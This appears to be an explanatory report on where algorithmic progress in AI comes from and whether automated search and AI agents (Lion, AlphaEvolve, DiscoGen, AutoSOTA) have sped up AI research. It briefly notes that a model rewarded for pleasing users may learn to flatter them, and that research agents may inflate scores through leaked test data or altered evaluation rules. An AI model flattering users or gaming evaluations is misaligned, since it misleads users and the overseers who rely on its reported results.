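Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible by training small models with and without various improvements and measuring how much computation each one saved. Together, the improvements they tested reduced computation by less than a factor of ten. The total was still less than a factor of 100 after adding published estimates for other changes.

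They then compared models of different sizes and found that one change saved more the larger the model was. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It largely replaced the LSTM, an older type that reads text one token at a time. To reach a modest level of performance, the transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM. For a higher level, it needed 29 times less. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the size of training runs in 2023:

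| Change | Computation saved by 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold |
| Smaller improvements together | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The top two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural way to divide up factors that multiply. Both save more in larger training runs, so much of the apparent progress in algorithms happened because companies could afford ever larger runs.

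This is a problem for the feedback model, which assumes that A can keep rising while the number of chips stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect unless T rises too. If real progress is anything like this, estimates of r from a period of rapidly growing computing power are too high. Chan and colleagues accept this point but add that most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training, which could make the estimates too low.

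The 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond these experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. Even if the difference in how transformers and LSTMs scale were 25% smaller or larger, the two main changes would still account for most of the gain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured algorithmic progress from published models but didn't have enough data to test whether it depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis also ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

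If they are right, faster tuning won't produce a takeoff. Most individual improvements increased efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5, and an AI system that found many more of them might soon run out. It would need to invent something comparable to the transformer. That may not require enormous experiments, since the transformer was already about 8 times as efficient in small experiments.

### Cheap proofs and expensive training runs

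Mathematics is one of the areas where AI models have come closest to inventions of this kind, but checking their attempts there takes little computation. Lean can check a formal proof on an ordinary computer, and a correct proof about matrices of every size needs no further test on large ones. Testing a training method, however, requires training a model with it, and the result may hold only at that model's scale.

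The table's better balance between model size and training text is an example. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more computing power to spend most of it on larger models and relatively little on more training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two methods perform about equally well in the range Kaplan tested and diverge only for larger models, where the difference matters most. They also warn that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones, so a search that relied on small tests would discard them.

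OpenAI's October release came from about 4,000 problems. Testing that many training methods one after another, in full-size runs of three months each, would take 1,000 years. Running all the tests at a thousandth of full size would use only as much computing power as four full runs, but a company could trust the results only if they carried over to full size.

Success in mathematics is therefore better evidence for some parts of AI research than for others. Making a routine run faster on a chip resembles the problems AlphaEvolve solved, because a program can measure the speed and check the output within seconds. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with such work than with designing new types of neural network. Progress could then speed up in programming, mathematics and other areas where results are quick to check, while areas that depend on slow feedback from the real world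 fall behind. Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about AI research as a whole, because AI agents can quickly try out changes and see which ones speed up their own work. For new architectures, though, that depends on how much the agents can learn from a small trial.

A mathematical discovery can also be important without improving AI. Most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication, but the galactic algorithms behind the 9/4 bound won't make any network faster. A theory that predicted from small runs how a method would perform at full size would be far more useful to AI developers, because they could reject bad methods almost as easily as Lean rejects a bad proof.

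## Have machines invented better methods for building AI, and has that sped up AI research?

Automated searches have found several new methods for training AI models, and Google has used at least one of them in a commercial product. Most of these searches tested candidate methods on small models, so researchers had to check which discoveries still worked at full size. The effect on the pace of AI research is harder to measure, and most of the figures come from the AI companies themselves.

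### Backpropagation from school mathematics

A neural network learns by comparing its predictions with the correct answers and changing its parameters to reduce the error. The standard method, backpropagation, works backwards from the error through the layers to calculate the gradient, a list of how much the error would change if each parameter increased slightly. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether evolutionary search could find a complete learning algorithm of this kind, starting from basic mathematical operations.

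Each candidate was a program with three parts. `Setup` chose the starting values, `Predict` calculated an answer for an example, and `Learn` changed the stored numbers once the correct answer was available. The programs could use 65 operations at the level of high-school mathematics, such as multiplying two numbers or taking a sine. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

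The evolutionary search started with empty programs. In each round, it picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them, usually made a random change to the copy, and discarded the oldest program in the population. One processor core could test thousands of programs per second, but when the task was to fit a simple linear relationship, only about one random program in ten million beat a standard method. The evolutionary search found such programs five times as often as random search did, and only the evolutionary search succeeded on harder, nonlinear data.

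For the nonlinear test, a two-layer neural network generated the data, and the programs could use only the operations that such a network needs. When the search used a single data set, the evolved program contained the network's parameters as fixed numbers. With 100 data sets that each required different parameters, fixed numbers no longer worked, and the search found a version of backpropagation.

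The evolved version takes a shortcut. Suppose the input is 2 and the first-layer parameter is also 2, which gives an intermediate value of 4. The second-layer parameter is 3, so the prediction is 12, while the correct answer is 14. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step has these effects:

| | Standard backpropagation | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the first-layer parameter | +0.12 | +0.12 |
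| Change to the second-layer parameter | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| New prediction | 13.06 | 12.80 |

Standard backpropagation multiplies the second change by the intermediate value of 4, but the evolved program omits this factor. Both methods still move the prediction towards 14.

Real and colleagues then allowed many more operations and used small photographs as data. The best evolved program told pairs of object types apart with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a human-designed two-layer network. It added noise to its inputs and scaled every gradient to the same length, two techniques researchers already knew to be useful. The search also adapted to the amount of training data. Adding noise makes it harder for a program to memorise its examples, and 8 of 30 runs evolved a way of doing this with only 80 examples, compared with none of 30 runs with 800.

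These techniques were mostly rediscoveries, and the search couldn't express some standard components of modern networks, such as convolution. People also had to work hard to interpret the programs. For example, a program might use the square of some variable as its learning rate because the value happened to suit the test data. Somebody had to find that line and replace it with an adjustable constant before the program could work elsewhere.

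### Lion

An optimiser is the part of a training program that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. AdamW, a standard choice for most large networks, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that parameters with large gradients don't change far more than the others at each step.

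*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for a better optimiser. Several of the researchers had worked on AutoML-Zero, but this search started from AdamW instead of an empty program, and it could combine 45 mathematical functions in any order. Starting from AdamW helped, since the best of more than two million randomly generated programs was still clearly worse than AdamW.

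Each trial took up to 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended training runs could be more than 10,000 times larger. Some searches kept improving their scores in these trials while their programs got worse on larger models. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs in stages. A program had to beat the existing optimiser on a task 10 times the original size before they tried it on one 100 times the original size. The search used about 3,000 chip-days. That is about six days on the 512 chips that one of the intended runs might use, although the search ran on an older type of chip.

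The winning program included an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and a roundabout calculation that divided a number by the square root of its own square. The result of that division is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The researchers replaced it with a sign function, removed the steps that made no difference, and merged two running averages into one. The core of the resulting optimiser, Lion, is short:

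```
step     = sign(0.9·momentum + 0.1·gradient)
momentum = 0.99·momentum + 0.01·gradient
parameter = parameter − learning_rate·step
```

Suppose a parameter has a momentum of 0.5 and a gradient of −2. The sum in the first line is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, so Lion lowers the parameter by the learning rate. If the gradient is −6, the sum is −0.15, and Lion raises the parameter by the same amount. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps only one running average per parameter, and this reduced the minimum number of chips needed to train one image model from 16 to 8.

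In image recognition, a model trained with Lion matched one twice its size trained with AdamW while using between a third and a fifth of the computation, depending on the test. With Lion, language models with up to 731 million parameters trained up to twice as fast. But among models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on much more text, Chen and colleagues found no difference in how well the models predicted text, although those trained with Lion scored slightly higher on other language tests. Much of the benefit therefore disappeared in the largest language-model runs, which matter most for a software feedback loop.

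Google has used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search advertisements. People had already used signs in an optimiser called signSGD, which has a different momentum rule. Lion is new in combining the sign with two different weightings of past gradients. It is also short enough for people to read and build on. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that the abrupt switch between −1 and 1 can cause convergence problems in some models, and that a later version smooths the transition with an arctangent.

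Another evolutionary search also arrived at sign-based updates, but kept some of Adam's scaling. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) treats this as further evidence that such updates work. However, the search used training runs of only 500 steps, and the paper acknowledges that some evolved settings may particularly suit short runs.

### A learning rule made of parameters

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives rewards, and a rule turns its experience into changes to its parameters. People usually write such rules as equations. At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the equations with a neural network, called a meta-network, and trained it on the experience of many agents playing games. The meta-network started with random parameters, so at first it changed the agents' parameters more or less at random.

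Training relied on a meta-gradient, which measures how the agents' performance after learning would respond to small changes in the rule. For example, a rule might have a single adjustable number, the learning rate, and train an agent with one parameter, w. The parameter starts at 0 and should be 10, and the error is (w − 10)². The gradient at the start is −20, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 2 and leaves an error of 64. A learning rate of 0.11 moves w to 2.2 and leaves an error of 60.84. Because the higher rate leaves a smaller error, training raises the rate. The real meta-network has far more adjustable numbers, and its agents learn over many steps.

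Oh and colleagues also had each agent make extra predictions without specifying what these should mean, and training determined how the meta-network used them. After training, some of these predictions anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how varied the agent's actions would be.

The researchers first trained a rule on 57 Atari games and then used it, unchanged, to train agents in two other collections of game environments. They trained a later version on all three collections and tested it on other games, including the puzzle Sokoban. They report that their rules beat or came close to the best existing ones on several benchmarks. Performance also rose as they added more varied training environments. They have released the code and the later rule, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

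The rule generalises better than a method that works on only one game, but it is harder for people to learn from than Lion because it consists of a network's parameters. It came from a series of small adjustments that each improved measured performance, rather than from forming a new idea and then testing it, as people usually think of invention. People designed the meta-network, and its design limits the rules it can represent, so a radically different kind of reinforcement learning might need a different one. People also have to choose the rewards, which is difficult outside games. For example, a language model rewarded for pleasing its users may learn to flatter them.

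### A faster routine for training Gemini

Training Gemini, Google's language model, requires multiplying many large matrices. A routine called a kernel divides these matrices into pieces that a chip can handle efficiently, and the best way to divide them depends on the matrices' shapes. Experts had written rules of thumb for choosing how to divide them. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found better rules, which made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

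AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a real case of AI speeding up the development of AI, but the effect was small. If the kernel ran 23% faster, its running time fell by about 19%. For that to cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only about 5%. If the efficiency of AI algorithms triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a 1% saving equals about three days of ordinary progress. AlphaEvolve would have to find many such savings, or much larger ones, to change the overall pace.

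In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported further uses of AlphaEvolve, including the design of its AI chips, and said the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of Klarna's models. A doubling is far more than 1%, but how much it adds to AI progress depends on how efficient the original training program was. All these figures come from Google or its customers.

Google's researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that analyse the numbers inside a language model, for instance to detect harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that the search started from a simple design and closed about half of the gap in test error between that design and the best performance possible. The team designed a test environment, ran a small search, investigated why the results were worse on new data, and fixed the problems.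 They then ran a larger search and had to fix the new computing bottlenecks it caused.

Besides speeding up a kernel, AlphaEvolve can propose learning algorithms for games in which players can't see all the information, such as poker. One family of methods tracks "regret", which is how much better each alternative action would have done, and chooses actions with high regret more often. According to *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, AlphaEvolve found a variant that outperformed the best existing methods. This variant adjusts the weight given to past regrets based on how much the regrets fluctuate during learning.

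### A hundred billion research tasks

To compare how well AI systems invent learning methods, researchers need many problems that the systems haven't seen before. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a program that assembles such problems from parts. For example, an AI agent might have to write a new error measure and network design for reinforcement learning. It can test its ideas on two games, and DiscoGen then scores the finished method on two games the agent hasn't seen.

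The number of tasks grows quickly because each task combines several choices. In one small field, predicting greenhouse gas levels, the agent can rewrite either or both of two program components, which gives three options. Each of four data sets can be used for development, for the final test, or for neither, and there are 50 ways to assign them with at least one for development and one for the test. The goal can be better performance, less time or less energy, and the agent can start from empty or working components. That makes 3 × 50 × 3 × 2 = 900 tasks.

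The 14 fields give about 99 billion combinations in total, but 98% of them come from one field, reinforcement learning with several agents. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend drawing tasks evenly from the fields.

They tested three openly available language models on a fixed selection of tasks. The Elo ratings in the table come from a system developed for chess, where a higher rating means that a player wins more often:

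| Method | Working solutions when changing one component | Working solutions when changing all components | Rating on unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard human methods | | | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 998 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 17.8% | 931 |
| Devstral 2 | 55.2% | 39.3% | 928 |

By the usual Elo formula, the 146-point gap between the standard methods and DeepSeek means the standard methods would win about 70% of comparisons. The agents could have matched the standard methods by implementing them, but they often made syntax errors or wrote code that worked only on data of the same shape as their test data. They did sometimes beat the standard methods. All three models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

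Agents also failed less often when they started from working code. DeepSeek's success rate was 92.4% on these tasks, compared with 75.4% when it had to fill in empty components. However, its programs often stayed close to the original code, so a high success rate on these tasks may reflect small changes to a known method.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly rewrote the instructions for the DeepSeek agent after seeing its results. Instructions developed on 30 different tasks led to better methods than those developed on a single task, with ratings of 1067 versus 965 on unseen data. The experiment used AI to improve an AI researcher, but only by changing its instructions, not the model's parameters.

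### From better scores to research questions

Other agents start from published research. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of eight agents that takes an AI paper, finds its code and data, gets the experiments running and then tries to beat the paper's main result. It reports success on 105 papers, with an average improvement of nearly 10% and about five hours spent on each. According to its case studies, some of the changes altered the architecture or the algorithm, not just the settings.

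The sample included only papers with public code and affordable experiments, and such papers are easier to improve on than most. One agent is supposed to reject gains that come from leaked test data or altered evaluation rules. But each search still optimizes the score on the published measure, so some improvements may not carry over to other data. In Goldie and colleagues' tests, methods often did worse on data that the agent hadn't used to develop them. A method that does 10% better on the original test is useful to people with similar data, but showing that it is better in general requires a separate test.

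In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions with unpublished answers to agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering for two projects, but the researchers who had worked on the original projects rejected both results. A further attempt at one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that agents can complete the programming and experiments without producing research that experts accept.

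### Has research become faster?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The share of work that a model leads doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If this work had previously taken 26% of the total time and now took none, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). This calculation leaves out any speedup from AI in the work that people still lead.

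Anthropic also reports that a model achieved a 52-fold speed-up on a task that involves making training code run faster. The task measures programming, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. If the amount of calculation stays the same, code can become 52 times faster only if it starts at less than 2% of the speed the hardware allows. By contrast, AlphaEvolve gained 23% on Gemini's kernel, which experts had already tuned. The 52-fold figure is good evidence that a model can optimise slow code, but it can't be applied to a company's whole training process, let alone to its research.

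In the same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still required human intervention. A system could meet OpenAI's definition by running experiments designed by people, without inventing a method.

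Measures of the overall pace show less change than these figures might lead readers to expect. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that results on OpenAI's real research tasks have been flat. This is his interpretation of the company's data, and tasks drawn from past projects may miss improvements in other parts of the work. But it is a useful check on claims based on how much code models write, since a company can produce much more code without learning much more from it.

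Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that AI doesn't yet speed up AI research enough to sustain accelerating progress. Their comparison relies partly on Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much more productive AI makes them, and those estimates may be wrong.

If AI research progressed twice as fast, the effect should eventually be visible in the models. For example, if the efficiency of AI algorithms normally triples in a year, it would instead rise ninefold. That wouldn't prove AI had caused the speedup, because companies are also hiring more researchers and buying more chips. To separate these causes, a company could give similar research teams the same computing power, let only some of them use AI, and compare how many of their methods still worked in full-size models.
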